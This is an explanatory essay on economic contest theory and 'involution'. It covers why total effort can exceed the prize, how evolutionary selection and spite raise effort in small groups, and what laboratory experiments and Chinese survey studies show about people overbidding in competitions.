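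With only two effort levels, players have to stop at the higher one. The choice of rule determines what would happen if they could go further. In a group of five players with Huang and Wang's effort levels of 1 and 15, a temperature of 1 and a prize of 72, each player loses 0.6 when all five choose 15. A player who could go to 16 while the others stayed at 15 would make a profit of about 13. The players settle at 15 only because the model doesn't allow 16, so their apparent equilibrium is weak evidence of where free competition would end.

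### How spending can exceed the prize

The same five players together spend 75 to compete for 72, yet high effort is a Nash equilibrium. Anyone who drops to an effort of 1 wins almost nothing and loses 1 instead of 0.6. They would all prefer to spend nothing, but the model doesn't allow it. Over-dissipation in an involution game may therefore result from a compulsory minimum effort rather than from any error by the players. This explanation fits a pupil who has to sit an exam but not a firm that can close.

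Randomising can also push total effort above the value of the prize, though only in individual contests. When the highest effort always wins, two players competing for a prize of 100 each choose an effort at random between 0 and 100. An effort of 30 then wins 30% of the time and breaks even on average, as does an effort of 80, so neither player can do better. Together they spend 100 on average, but the total is above 100 in half of all contests. That half is the two-player case of the 44% to 50% range that Baye and colleagues calculated. The total is above 150 in an eighth of contests. Rational bidders can therefore end up in one ruinous bidding war, but not in a long run of them with no low-effort contests in between.

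Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, argue that spending can exceed the prize on average even when players don't randomise. They were trying to reconcile the high spending in experiments with the "Tullock paradox", the observation that real lobbyists often spend very little compared with what is at stake. The paradox is a problem for the simplest contest model, in which identical players with r = 1 always waste at least half the prize. Other economists have attributed the low spending to risk aversion, differences in how much rivals value the prize, uncertainty about the number of rivals, and the difficulty of getting groups to lobby together.

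Dickson and colleagues suggest instead that each further portion of the prize is worth less to the player who receives it. If v(z) is the value of receiving z, and effort costs 1 per unit, the dissipation rate at r = 1 becomes

((n − 1)/n) × v′(V/n),

where v′ is the value of one more unit. Total effort exceeds the prize when v′ is above n/(n − 1). With two players, this means that one more unit of the prize must be worth more to them than two units of effort.

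This result depends on the assumption of diminishing value, which the model applies to what players receive but not to what they spend. A dollar of prize can therefore be worth several dollars of effort. The prize doesn't have to be divisible, since a lottery for the whole of a small prize gives a similar result if players value it in the same way. The assumption makes sense if the prize and the effort are different things, such as pollution permits and lobbyists' fees. If both are cash and players care only about how much they end up with, nobody would knowingly pay two dollars for one, and the limit holds again.

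Even where the assumption is reasonable, the size of the excess depends partly on how it is measured. Suppose two players each value a portion of size z at √z. For a prize of 0.02, each puts in 0.025, so their total effort is 250% of the prize. For a prize of 200, each puts in 2.5, so the total is only 2.5% of the prize. Dickson and colleagues propose dividing the players' loss by the most value they could have got from the prize, a measure that can't exceed 100% on average in equilibrium. In this example it is 25% for both prizes, half the figure for the standard two-player contest.

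## The selection view: beating rivals matters more than gaining

In the contest view, players compare what they get with what they could have got by choosing differently. In a small group, players who instead copy whoever is doing best can end up putting in much more effort than the Nash level.

The two players who divide a prize of 100 in proportion to their effort settle at an effort of 25 each, which leaves each with a payoff of 25. If one of them raises effort to 35, that player's payoff falls to 23.3, so the move is a mistake by Nash standards. But the rival's payoff falls further, to 16.7, and anyone comparing the two payoffs would conclude that 35 is the better strategy. If the rival copies it, both payoffs fall to 15, and the next player to go higher will again end up ahead of the other.

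With this sharing rule, the gap between two players' payoffs is the difference in their efforts multiplied by (V/X − 1), where V is the value of the prize and X is the total effort of all players. The player who puts in more effort is ahead as long as total effort is below the value of the prize. If players copy whoever is ahead, effort keeps rising until the total equals that value. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) works out where this process settles under Tullock's general rule, and finds that total effort can exceed the value of the prize.

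### A stability test for small populations

The original definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes an infinite population. A single newcomer then has no noticeable effect on everyone else's average payoff, so it can spread only by earning more itself. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, adapted the definition to populations small enough for one individual to affect that average.

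Suppose all n players put in the same effort, y, and one of them changes to x. Effort x can invade if the player using it now earns strictly more than each of the others, and y is stable if no x can invade. It doesn't matter what the deviator earned before the change. The deviator faces n − 1 players who use y, while each of the others faces n − 2 players who use y and one who uses x. The deviator can therefore get ahead by earning more or by making the others earn less.

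Schaffer called the resulting behaviour "spiteful", because a player using a stable strategy acts partly to reduce competitors' payoffs. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, describes a spiteful act as one that reduces the recipient's payoff more than the actor's. Going from 25 to 35 in the example is spiteful in this sense, even if the player never thinks about the rival, because it lowers the player's payoff by 1.7 and the rival's by 8.3.

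Schaffer found that spite is stronger in smaller populations. One of his examples was the hawk-dove game, in which animals competing for a resource either fight or back down. According to Neill (2004), Schaffer found that the stable strategy is to fight more often in smaller populations, and that the difference from an infinite population disappears as the population grows.

### How much effort is stable

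The payoff gap between a deviator at x and any one of the n − 1 players at y is

V(x^r − y^r) / (x^r + (n − 1)y^r) − (x − y).

The gap is zero when x equals y. For y to be stable, it must not be positive at any other x, so the gap has to reach its maximum at x = y. Its slope with respect to x is

n r V x^(r − 1) y^r / (x^r + (n − 1)y^r)² − 1.

Setting x = y reduces this to rV/(ny) − 1, which is zero when

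y = rV/n.

Total effort is n times this, or rV, so the dissipation rate is simply r.

A 1% increase in effort raises a player's own share by r(1 − 1/n)%, which is the only gain a Nash player counts. It also lowers each rival's share by r/n%, so the gap between the player and each rival widens by r% of V/n. Under selection, the player keeps raising effort until this wider gap no longer covers the added cost. The Nash dissipation rate is r(n − 1)/n, so stable effort is always n/(n − 1) times Nash effort.

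For two players and a prize of 100, this means that total effort doubles.

| r | Nash total effort | Stable total effort | Nash payoff each | Stable payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 150 | 12.5 | −25 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0 | −50 |

### Why a losing strategy can survive

When r is above 1, every player loses money at the stable effort, and any of them could avoid the loss by putting in nothing. That deviation also needs checking, because a zero slope doesn't rule it out. For r above 1, the gap curve bends first upwards and then downwards, so it could have a second peak at zero effort.

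If one player puts in nothing while the others stay at rV/n, the quitter gets zero and each of the others gets

V/(n − 1) − rV/n.

This is positive when r is below n/(n − 1), so the quitter falls behind. When r equals n/(n − 1), the quitter ties with the others. So an effort of rV/n passes Schaffer's test over the same range of r for which the symmetric Nash equilibrium exists.

With two players and r = 1.5, for example, each puts in 75 and loses 25. A player who quits avoids that loss but leaves the whole prize to the rival, who now gains 25. The quitter is better off than before but worse off than the rival. If players look only at who is ahead, quitting seems like a failure, and nobody copies it.

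This depends on losers not getting their effort back. *Evolutionarily Stable Behavior in Winner-Pay Contests* (Shunda, 2010) studies competitions in which only the winner pays, such as states offering tax breaks to attract a film studio. The stable bid is rV/(1 + r), which is above the Nash bid but always below the value of the prize. With two players, r = 1 and a prize of 100, the stable bid is 50 and the Nash bid is 33. A population bidding more than 100 would be easy to invade, because its members would lose money whenever they won, while a newcomer bidding less than 100 would sometimes win at a profit. This limit doesn't apply in an involution game, where nobody gets their effort back.

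However, Leininger shows that under selection, average total effort can't exceed nV/(n − 1) for n players and a prize worth V, no matter how sharply shares respond to effort. For a prize of 100, the limit is 200 for two players, 125 for five and about 105 for twenty. When the highest effort always wins, the stable strategy for two players is to choose at random between 0 and 200 instead of between 0 and 100, so each spends 100 on average instead of 50.

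### Why the effect fades in large populations

A player who wins an extra unit of the prize takes it from all the others together. If there is only one rival, that rival loses the full unit, and the gap between them grows by two units. With 19 rivals, each loses about a twentieth of a unit on average, so their losses add little to the player's lead. The player then gets ahead almost entirely by raising their own payoff, which is all a Nash player tries to do.

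| Players | Nash total effort (r = 1, V = 100) | Stable total effort | Extra effort above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 100% |
| 5 | 80 | 100 | 25% |
| 20 | 95 | 100 | 5% |

The gap closes because Nash effort rises toward the stable level. This limits how much overbidding selection can explain. In a group of four, selection accounts for overbidding of 33%, well short of the 72% median in Sheremeta's survey of experiments.

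These figures assume that the players in the contest are the whole population. If n players at a time come at random from a larger population of N, stable total effort becomes

r × (n − 1)/n × N/(N − 1) × V.

With pairs drawn from a population of ten, r = 1 and a prize of 100, total effort is about 56 instead of 100. With a population of 1,000, it is barely above the Nash level of 50, because most of the people a deviator has to outperform are in other contests, where the deviator's extra effort doesn't hurt them. Spite therefore depends on both how many people players compare themselves with and how many they face at once. The theory is a good fit for two shops on the same street that watch only each other, and might be for a class of ten pupils competing for two prizes, but not for a national exam with millions of candidates.

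The same effect appears in the two-level involution game. With five players, efforts of 1 or 2 and β equal to 1, the first player to switch to high effort gains from it only if the prize is above 7.5, but ends up ahead of the others whenever the prize is above 6. At a prize of 7, the switcher's payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.33, while the others' payoffs fall to 0.17. Under selection, high effort by everyone becomes stable at a prize of 9, instead of 11.25 under Nash. Both selection thresholds are four fifths of the Nash ones. Wang and Hui's model assumes an infinite population, so it leaves out this effect and may understate how easily high effort spreads in a small, closed group.

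### Selection on preferences instead of strategies

So far the players have copied levels of effort without any particular goal. Leininger (2008), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, asks what happens if they choose their effort rationally but differ in what they want. Each player maximises

own payoff − α × rival's payoff.

A selfish player has an α of zero, a spiteful one has a positive α and an altruist has a negative one. Pairs of players meet at random and play the Nash equilibrium for their preferences. Preferences that earn players more, after subtracting the cost of effort from their winnings, then become more common.

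Suppose a selfish player faces a spiteful one with an α of 1, who cares only about the gap between their payoffs. For a prize of 100 and r = 1, the spiteful player puts in 44.4, and the selfish player's best reply is to cut back to 22.2. The spiteful player earns a material payoff of 22.2 and the selfish one earns 11.1. Being known to care about winning is therefore an advantage, because it leads a sensible opponent to put in less effort.

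But two selfish players would each have kept 25, so the spiteful player has beaten this opponent and still done worse than a selfish player would have against another selfish player. Whether spite spreads depends on how often selfish players meet each other. Leininger finds that the stable value of α in a population of N people is 1/(N − 1), which is 1 for two people, 0.1 for eleven and zero for an infinite population. In a population of eleven, each player puts in 27.5, a tenth more than the selfish level of 25.

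Schaffer's test selects the same efforts when applied directly to strategies, at least in the two-player contests the model covers. So people who blindly imitate their rivals and people with a rational taste for beating them end up making the same effort, and high effort alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart would require changing what players can observe about their rivals, as some experimenters have done.

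Preferences of this kind may also affect whether players fight at all. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) apply Schaffer's test to small sets of players, such as countries in the same region, that can either accept a peaceful division of a resource or fight over it. They find that players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some divisions that ordinary Nash players would accept.

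### Uncertain and costly entry

Job applicants usually don't know how many others are on the shortlist. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) models this by letting each of n potential players take part with probability p. Participants choose their effort without knowing how many rivals they have.

Uncertainty changes both the Nash effort and the stable effort, but the stable effort is still n/(n − 1) times the Nash effort. It also makes over-dissipation less likely, since fewer players take part. With two potential players, expected total effort is rVp². At r = 1.5 and a prize of 100, expected total effort exceeds the prize only if each player takes part more than about 82% of the time.

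The results change more when players decide whether to enter and pay a fixed cost if they do. Selection then acts on the probability of entering as well as on effort. Gu and colleagues find that players enter at least as often as in the Nash equilibrium, and that total spending can exceed the prize even when r is below 1.

Suppose three players compete for a prize of 100 with r = 0.75, and entering costs 20. In the evolutionary equilibrium, they all enter and put in 25 each. Their effort totals 75, but entry costs bring total spending to 135, so each player loses about 12. A player who stayed out would get zero, but would fall behind the other two, who would then gain 5 each. With these numbers, total spending exceeds the prize (over-dissipation) for any entry cost between about 8 and 61. Nash players facing an entry cost of 20 would sometimes stay out, and their total spending would average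 less than the prize.

This makes over-dissipation seem much less unusual, because many competitions require something before the real contest starts, such as a portfolio, a prototype or a preparatory course. Some of what competitors spend on entry is wasted, such as weeks of work on a portfolio that nobody else will use, but an application fee goes to whoever collects it.

### Would people keep copying a strategy that loses money?

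Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, finds the behaviour behind these results implausible, because players who can avoid a loss by doing nothing shouldn't need to see somebody else do it first.

*Imitative learning in Tullock contests* (Sano, 2006), an earlier version of the article, models the copying explicitly. In each period, some players copy the effort of whoever had the highest payoff in the previous period. Very occasionally, a player tries an effort level at random. As long as r is below n/(n − 1), everyone's effort is rV/n nearly all the time, as Schaffer's static test predicts.

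Sano then restricts imitation so that players copy the leader only if the leader didn't lose money, and cut their effort to zero if everyone did. Nothing changes when r is 1 or less, because the stable effort doesn't cause losses. When r is above 1, over-dissipation can no longer last, and imitation drives effort up only to V/n, where everyone breaks even.

With two players, r = 1.5 and a prize of 100, that point is 50 each. If one player then tries 60, that player's payoff is −3.2 and the other's is −6.8. Under the original rule the other player would copy 60, but now both give up. Soon one of them notices that no one is competing for the prize and enters again, and the other follows.

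Sano concludes that players end up either at V/n, where their total effort equals the prize, or at zero. That may overstate the waste. Under the model's rules, the first player to return could choose any effort below V/n and the other would copy it, so the players should sometimes be at these lower levels too. Sano also suggests that a large entry fee would discourage anyone from starting again after a collapse, but in the model by Gu and colleagues, entry costs help push total spending above the prize. The difference comes from whether players are willing to keep losing money.

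One defence of the original result is that players who care only about relative payoff aren't really losing, since nobody is behind at the stable effort. Sano replies that the players behave as if they cared about relative payoff because they copy whoever is ahead, so this apparent goal can't justify the copying.

This reply works against blind imitation, but not against people who want to beat their rivals. Sano's restriction also relies on players being able to see that a strategy loses money. That is easy in Sano's model, where effort earns a guaranteed share of the prize. But if the same two players each put in 75 for a chance to win the whole prize, one wins 100 and profits by 25. An observer who copied the winner would see nothing wrong, although the strategy loses 25 on average. Players also cannot drop to zero where a minimum effort is compulsory.

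Imitation also requires players to know what their rivals are spending. Sano points out that they often won't know this if the spending includes bribes, and that they would then have to learn from their own results, which could lead to a quite different outcome.

### Is it over-dissipation if the losers pay for the prize?

Leininger, one of the economists who derived the original result, later argued that the debate about over-dissipation was "somewhat contrived". In the 2019 paper, he starts from the claim that nature has no outside source of prizes. Whatever one animal wins is no longer available to the others, so the losers should count it as a loss. If they share that loss equally, the winner gains V and each loser loses V/(n − 1). Each player therefore has nV/(n − 1) at stake, the difference between winning and losing.

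Economists call this a transfer contest. Putting the larger stake into the Nash formula gives

r(n − 1)/n² × nV/(n − 1) = rV/n,

which is exactly the stable effort. A population shaped by selection therefore behaves like a group of ordinary selfish players who have to pay for one another's prizes. With two players and a prize of 100, each has 200 at stake, so a total effort of 200 at r = 2 uses up the full stake but doesn't exceed it.

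The mathematics is sound, and it applies directly to some political contests. When an industry wins a tariff, its customers pay higher prices whether or not they lobbied against it, so it can make sense for both sides to spend heavily. This can explain an effort of rV/n in such contests without imitation or spite.

It is less convincing as a reason to stop calling the result over-dissipation. A student who doesn't get a university place misses out on something but doesn't lose a place they already had. When the prize comes from outside the group, V is still the right amount to compare total effort with. If the prize is taken from the losers, the players as a group gain nothing from it. Two players who spend 200 fighting over a transfer of 100 end up 200 poorer between them, whereas with an outside prize they would be only 100 poorer.

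## The behavioural view: people compete harder than equilibrium predicts

Each explanation so far implies a particular level of effort, but in most real competitions nobody can check that prediction, because outsiders can see who won but not how much each competitor put in. Economists therefore run contests in the laboratory, where they set the prize and rules and record every bid. Participants usually bid more than the Nash equilibrium level, and in many experiments they lose money on average.

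### A standard contest experiment

Sheremeta describes a typical experiment from 2010. Four students each receive an endowment of 120 units of laboratory money and compete for a prize that is also worth 120. Each privately chooses a bid, and a computer draws the winner, with each player's chance of winning equal to their share of the total bids. The winner receives the prize, and all four lose their bids but keep the rest of their endowment. The computer then sorts the students into new groups and they play again, for a total of 30 periods.

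In equilibrium, each student would bid 22.5 and gain 7.5 per period on average. The students actually bid 34.1 on average, 52% more than that, and so lost 4.1 per period. Each group spent about 136 competing for a prize of 120.

Some experimenters keep the same opponents together in every period, which gives them a chance to learn to hold back. Others change the opponents between periods, which makes this much harder and brings each period closer to the one-off contest in the theory. Still others run the contest only once, so nobody can learn from earlier results.

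Millner and Pratt were the first to find overbidding, in a 1989 experiment with an $8 prize. Their participants could bid up to $12 and faced a new opponent each period. The 12% excess they found is small by later standards. They also found large differences between people in identical positions, which later experiments have confirmed.

### How much people overbid

Sheremeta's 2013 survey pools 39 average bids from 30 studies. In 28 of the studies, people bid significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The other two studies both set low limits on bids, one at 20 for a prize of 72 and the other at 24 for a prize of 32. The median excess is 72%, and individual results range from 30% below equilibrium to 256% above it.

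Total spending exceeds the prize in 20 of the 39 results. These include 17 of the 21 contests with three or more players, but only 3 of the 18 with two players, and one of those 3 exceeds it only slightly.

The theory also doesn't explain the differences between people, because identical players bid the same amount in this contest's only equilibrium. In Sheremeta's *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* (2016), 184 students competed once in pairs for $8. Their bids ranged from $0 to $10, although anyone who bids more than $8 loses money even if they win. The average bid was $3.62, and 79% of the students bid more than the equilibrium amount of $2.

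Part of this variation reflects personal characteristics. People who dislike risk or losses tend to bid less, but these aversions can't explain the overall excess because they normally push bids below the standard prediction. *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects, and Individual Preferences in Contests* (Price and Sheremeta, 2015) found that women bid about 25% more than men, and that people who called religion very important in their daily lives bid about 26% less than others. The same person's bids also vary from period to period. People tend to bid more after a win, although winning one draw doesn't improve their chances in the next.

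### What makes overbidding larger or smaller

Sheremeta used a regression to estimate how overbidding changes with each feature of an experiment, holding the others fixed. Two later papers reanalysed the same 39 results. Chowdhury and Moffatt (2017), in *A Comment on the Endowment Effect*, allowed the effect to level off or reverse as the endowment grows. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *A Meta-Comment on Cross-Cultural Differences*, added a measure of each country's ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity.

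| | 2013 model | 2017 model | 2023 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each additional player | 0.204 | 0.199 | 0.212 |
| Endowment divided by prize | 0.431 | 2.373 | 3.065 |
| The same ratio, squared | – | −0.815 | −1.123 |
| Playing only once | 0.293 | 0.341 | 0.449 |
| Variation explained (adjusted) | 45% | 54% | 61% |

A coefficient of 0.20 means that overbidding rises by 20 percentage points, for example from 50% to 70%. Adding a player has roughly this effect in all three models. In the 2017 model, raising the endowment from half the prize to the full prize increases overbidding by about 58 points. Overbidding peaks when the endowment is 1.46 times the prize and then declines, perhaps because people with plenty of money care less about winning more. Keeping the same opponents makes no significant difference in any of the models, so there is little sign that people learn to collude.

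The effect of playing only once is not statistically significant in the 2013 model but is clearly significant in the 2023 one. This estimate rests on seven results from three studies, and one study supplied five of them. It makes sense that inexperienced people overbid more, and repeated experiments provide stronger evidence for this. Average bids usually fall over the course of these experiments, though they stay above equilibrium.

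Chowdhury and Moffatt warn that their reanalysis could not give more weight to more precise results, because many studies don't report standard errors and some don't even report how many people took part. A small experiment therefore counts as much as a large one. Chowdhury and Marini say that their reanalysis falls short of best practice in meta-analysis. They find less overbidding in more diverse countries, but they have data from only five countries and caution against reading much into it.

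The effect of group size also needs careful interpretation. Sheremeta reports an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy with a prize of 1,000:

| Players | Equilibrium bid | Average bid | Overbidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 30% |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 61% |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 230% |

People bid almost the same amount whether they had one rival or eight. The equilibrium bid falls as the number of rivals grows, so overbidding rose. With nine players, total spending was nearly three times the prize.

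*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that the theory predicts the direction of changes in effort better than its level. Total effort rises with the prize and the number of players, and falls when players are unequal. The result for the number of players only weakly supports the theory, however, because total effort would also rise if people ignored how many rivals they had.

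### Wanting to win

One reason people bid more than the prize justifies is that they enjoy winning. Sheremeta tested this at the end of the 2010 experiment by asking the students to bid for a prize of zero. They knew they would have to pay their bids and that the winner would get nothing. More than 40% still bid something, and these students also tended to have bid more for the real prize (correlation 0.31).

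If winning is worth an extra w to each player, the equilibrium bid becomes

(n − 1)(V + w)/n².

Winning would have to be worth about 62 on top of the prize of 120 to produce the average bid of 34.1 in that experiment. That seems a lot for the pleasure of winning a computer's random draw, particularly as more than half the students bid nothing when there was no prize. Perhaps they enjoy winning only when something is at stake, but the zero-prize test can't measure that.

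The test may also exaggerate the pleasure of winning. Some students may have bid because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Others may have been confused in both contests, which would produce the same correlation.

The effect of group size is also hard to explain by the pleasure of winning. If that pleasure is a fixed amount, it raises bids by the same percentage however many players there are. To fit the results of Lim and his co-authors, winning would have to be worth about 300 against one rival, 610 against three and 2,300 against eight. Beating eight people may well be more satisfying than beating one, but probably not by that much.

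### Making mistakes

Bids could also be too high because people find the contest hard to understand. Economists model this with quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better bids more often but don't always choose the best one. In the usual version, the probability of a bid is proportional to

exp(expected payoff / μ),

where μ measures how error-prone people are. When μ is close to zero they play the Nash equilibrium, and when it is very large they choose at random between zero and the highest bid allowed. Expected payoffs depend on how often the others make mistakes, so the model solves for everyone's behaviour together.

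Bidding too much reduces earnings only slightly in these experiments. In the four-player contest for 120, a student who bids 45 instead of 22.5 while the others stay at 22.5 gains 3 on average instead of 7.5. Including the endowment, the student's average payoff falls by less than 4%. The mistake is also hard to notice because a high bid often wins the draw.

This model predicts that the highest permitted bid will affect behaviour even if nobody should want to bid that much. Sheremeta tested this in 2011 with two versions of a four-player contest for 120, whose equilibrium bid is again 22.5. When people could bid up to 60, they bid 29.3 on average, which is above the equilibrium and close to the 30 that random choice would produce. Lowering the limit to 40 reduced the average bid to 21.0, slightly below the equilibrium and close to the new random-choice average of 20.

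This is good evidence that the excess depends on how much room people have to make mistakes, but it has other possible explanations. A limit of 40 stops anyone from bidding 50, whatever their reason for wanting to. The lower endowment also made the students poorer, which may have made them more careful.

Two experiments give more direct evidence of confusion. In Sheremeta's one-shot experiment, students took a five-question quiz on the rules before bidding, and those with more correct answers bid less. In another experiment, pairs who discussed their bids and decided together bid 25% less than individuals. Larger groups of competitors also leave more room to bid too much by mistake, because the equilibrium bid gets closer to zero while the highest permitted bid stays the same. Mistakes therefore fit the effect of group size better than a fixed pleasure of winning does.

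Wrong guesses about rivals can't fully explain the overbidding, since no rival's bid makes it worth bidding more than a quarter of the prize. Sheremeta asked the students what they thought their rivals had bid, and 91% had bid more than the best reply to their own guess.

People tend to overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones, but this doesn't explain why they bid more than equilibrium predicts either. Sheremeta calculates that in two-player contests it should lower bids from 25% of the prize to about 13%, because it makes a 50% chance seem less valuable. In contests with many players it can raise bids, but with 15 players they would rise only from 6% of the prize to about 7%.

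People may also bid carelessly because the experimenter has given them the money. Price and Sheremeta (2011), in *Endowment Effects in Contests*, found more overbidding when people received one large sum for the whole experiment than a smaller amount each period. Their later experiment found less overbidding when people had to earn the money first. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how much people would overspend with their own savings, though people still overbid with earned money.

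### Comparing themselves with rivals

Experimenters can test directly for a taste for beating rivals, whether or not selection favours one. In Sheremeta's one-shot experiment, students also did a separate task in which they chose between dividing money equally with a stranger and various unequal divisions. Those who gave up some of the combined total to finish ahead also bid more in the contest. In a 2012 experiment, Mago and her co-authors estimated that 67% of participants behaved as if they cared about their relative payoff and 51% showed a positive value for winning itself, though the same person can have both motives.

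In an experiment by Masiliunas, Mengel and Reiss, people overbid less when they faced a computer whose bids they knew in advance. They had no human rival to beat, but they also had an easier problem to solve, so the result is consistent with both rivalry and confusion as causes of overbidding.

The relative-payoff explanation fits the evidence on group size poorly. It predicts that overbidding falls from 100% with two players to 12.5% with nine, whereas Lim and his co-authors found more overbidding in larger groups. It could account for all the overbidding in their two-player contests but very little of it with nine players.

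### Acting on impulse

Most experiments test one explanation at a time, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Sheremeta's one-shot experiment tested several on the same 184 students. Besides the contest, the quiz and the sharing task, the students played a contest with a prize of zero, made choices involving risk and losses, and took a mathematics test.

The students also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Sheremeta treats a low score as a sign of impulsiveness. In the contest, the tempting answer may be to bid half the prize, which was one of the most common bids.

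Understanding of the rules, mathematical ability, competitive preferences and the desire to win each helped predict bids when Sheremeta looked at them separately. When he analysed them together with impulsiveness, only impulsiveness remained statistically significant, and he concludes that it is the most important cause of overbidding.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The test requires arithmetic as well as patience, and its scores correlate with most of the other measures. It may have come out ahead because it captures a bit of each. Sheremeta also didn't change how impulsive anyone was, for example by making some students wait before bidding.

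The result may not apply to competitions in which people spend time instead of money. Breaban, Noussair and Popescu (2018), in *Contests with money and time*, ran both kinds of contest, and the highest bid always won. People overbid in both and lost on average, but those who scored higher on the reflection test made better decisions only when bidding money. The difference matters for involution because much of what students and employees spend is time.

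### Overestimating their own effort

Overconfidence seems an obvious reason to compete too hard, but it can also make people compete less. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris consider players who each believe that a unit of their own effort counts for λ units, where λ is greater than 1. Each then puts in

λ(n − 1)V/(λ + n − 1)².

Suppose λ is 1.5 and the prize is 100. With six players, each puts in 17.8 instead of 13.9, and their total effort rises from 83 to 107. With two players, each puts in 24 instead of 25. A player who expects to win sees less need for extra effort, while one who expects to lose thinks extra effort will help more than it does. More confidence raises effort as long as λ is below n − 1 and lowers it above that.

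At the turning point, each player puts in a quarter of the prize, which is the most that any level of confidence can produce. This kind of overconfidence therefore can't cause overbidding between two players, and can cause at most 33% overbidding among four. Lim and his co-authors found average bids above a quarter of the prize in groups of every size, so something else must have raised them.

The prediction also depends on what people are overconfident about. Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst assumed in 2011 that an overconfident player underestimates the cost of effort, and found that such a player works harder even against a single rival. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris leave a laboratory test of their model to future research. A standard contest experiment leaves little room for such a test, because participants know exactly how much each unit of their bid counts. Students preparing for an exam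 can much more easily overestimate what another hour of study will do.

### Feuds between rivals

A recent experiment shows how people respond to a rival who puts in far too much effort. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* is mainly about cheating, but participants also chose their effort. Each contestant faced the same rival for 20 rounds, and the two split a prize in proportion to their effort, with an advantage for one contestant if only their team cheated. In equilibrium, each would put in 15, or 13.3 if only one team cheated.

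Average effort in the four main versions of the experiment was between 16.5 and 18.9, which is 15% to 32% above equilibrium. It started at 22 to 27 in the first round and fell quickly, which suggests that some of the early excess came from confusion. But the excess did not disappear, and in two versions effort began to rise again after the first five rounds.

The gap was widest when a rival made an extremely large effort. If neither team cheated, the best reply to an effort of 40 would be about 9, and the best reply to 60 would be zero. People tended to keep competing instead, and some pairs had repeated rounds of very high effort. Wu and Bayer, who ran the experiment, suggest these were "ongoing feuds".

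Mistakes could explain part of this, because someone whose best reply is close to zero effort can only err by putting in too much. Two people who both stayed confused might also look as if they were feuding. But these contestants received a share of the prize rather than a chance of winning it, and they saw both efforts and the resulting shares after every round, so luck couldn't obscure the effect of a bad decision.

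### Perceived involution in China

Laboratory contests leave out much of what people in China mean by *neijuan*, such as the pressure to keep up with classmates or stay late at work. Psychologists have tried to measure this with questionnaires. For *"Neijuan" in China*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) interviewed students and employees and identified four themes: scarce resources, social norms, psychological stress and competitive behaviour. They then wrote an 18-item questionnaire. The items include whether most people nearby keep working after meeting the minimum requirements, and whether people gain recognition by competing.

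The researchers also described situations at university or at work and measured how inclined people were to join in the competition. Questionnaire scores correlated with this inclination at 0.61 among 171 students and 0.66 among 203 employees. For the students, the inclination correlated most strongly with social norms (0.59) and weakly with stress (0.16). For the employees, it correlated most strongly with scarce resources (0.59), followed by stress (0.48).

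This suggests that students may compete because everyone else seems to, while employees may be responding more to a shortage of rewards. But the correlations don't show which came first. People who are already inclined to compete may pay more attention to the competition around them, or choose more competitive classmates and workplaces.

The questionnaire can show who feels caught up in involution, but not how much effort they make or whether it is excessive. Many items are about other people, and the stress items are about how the respondent feels. The total score also combines things that don't always rise together. Among the employees in an earlier sample, those who reported more competitive behaviour around them tended to report less stress, with a correlation of −0.42.

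*The Psychology of Involution* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines types of involution, its social and cultural predictors and its psychological outcomes. Distress would be a real harm from competing that laboratory bids don't capture. But a student can be exhausted at the Nash level of effort or feel fine while working far beyond it, so distress alone doesn't show whether students are overbidding. To find that out, researchers would need to know how many hours students work, how much of a burden those hours are and how much each extra hour improves their chances.

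## Whether effort buys a share or a chance

Experimenters can separate some of these motives by comparing a share contest, where effort earns part of the prize, with a lottery, where it earns a chance of winning the whole prize. A given effort earns the same on average in both, so players who care only about their average winnings should choose the same effort in each. The dilemma and contest views therefore predict no difference.

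Some of the behavioural explanations predict a difference in effort between lotteries and share contests. People who enjoy winning should put more effort into a lottery, because only a lottery has a winner. People who overestimate their chances should also put more into a lottery, because a share contest has no odds to misjudge. A wish to finish ahead of a rival should matter equally in both, since extra effort widens the average gap between the players by the same amount. Copying successful rivals can raise effort under either rule, though the rule affects who looks successful.

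### Three ways to award the same prize

In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) had 144 students compete in pairs for a prize of 100, with a random opponent each period. Every student played 20 periods under each of three rules. Under the first, the better performer took the whole prize. Under the second, a lottery, each student's chance of winning the prize depended on their share of the pair's total performance. Under the third, the pair divided the prize in proportion to their performance.

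An effort of e cost e²/100, so an effort of 50 cost 25 and an effort of 100 cost 100, the value of the prize. The computer multiplied each student's effort by a random number to get their performance. The number was between 0.5 and 1.5 in half the sessions (low luck) and between 0 and 2 in the others (high luck). Without enough luck, the better-performer contest would have no equilibrium in which each player chooses a single definite effort.

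| Rule | Luck | Predicted effort | Average effort | Predicted payoff | Average payoff | Standard deviation of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer wins | Low | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 47.1 |
| Better performer wins | High | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 | 49.0 |
| Lottery | Low | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 | 49.7 |
| Lottery | High | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 | 49.5 |
| Shares | Low | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 | 16.5 |
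| Shares | High | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 | 27.2 |

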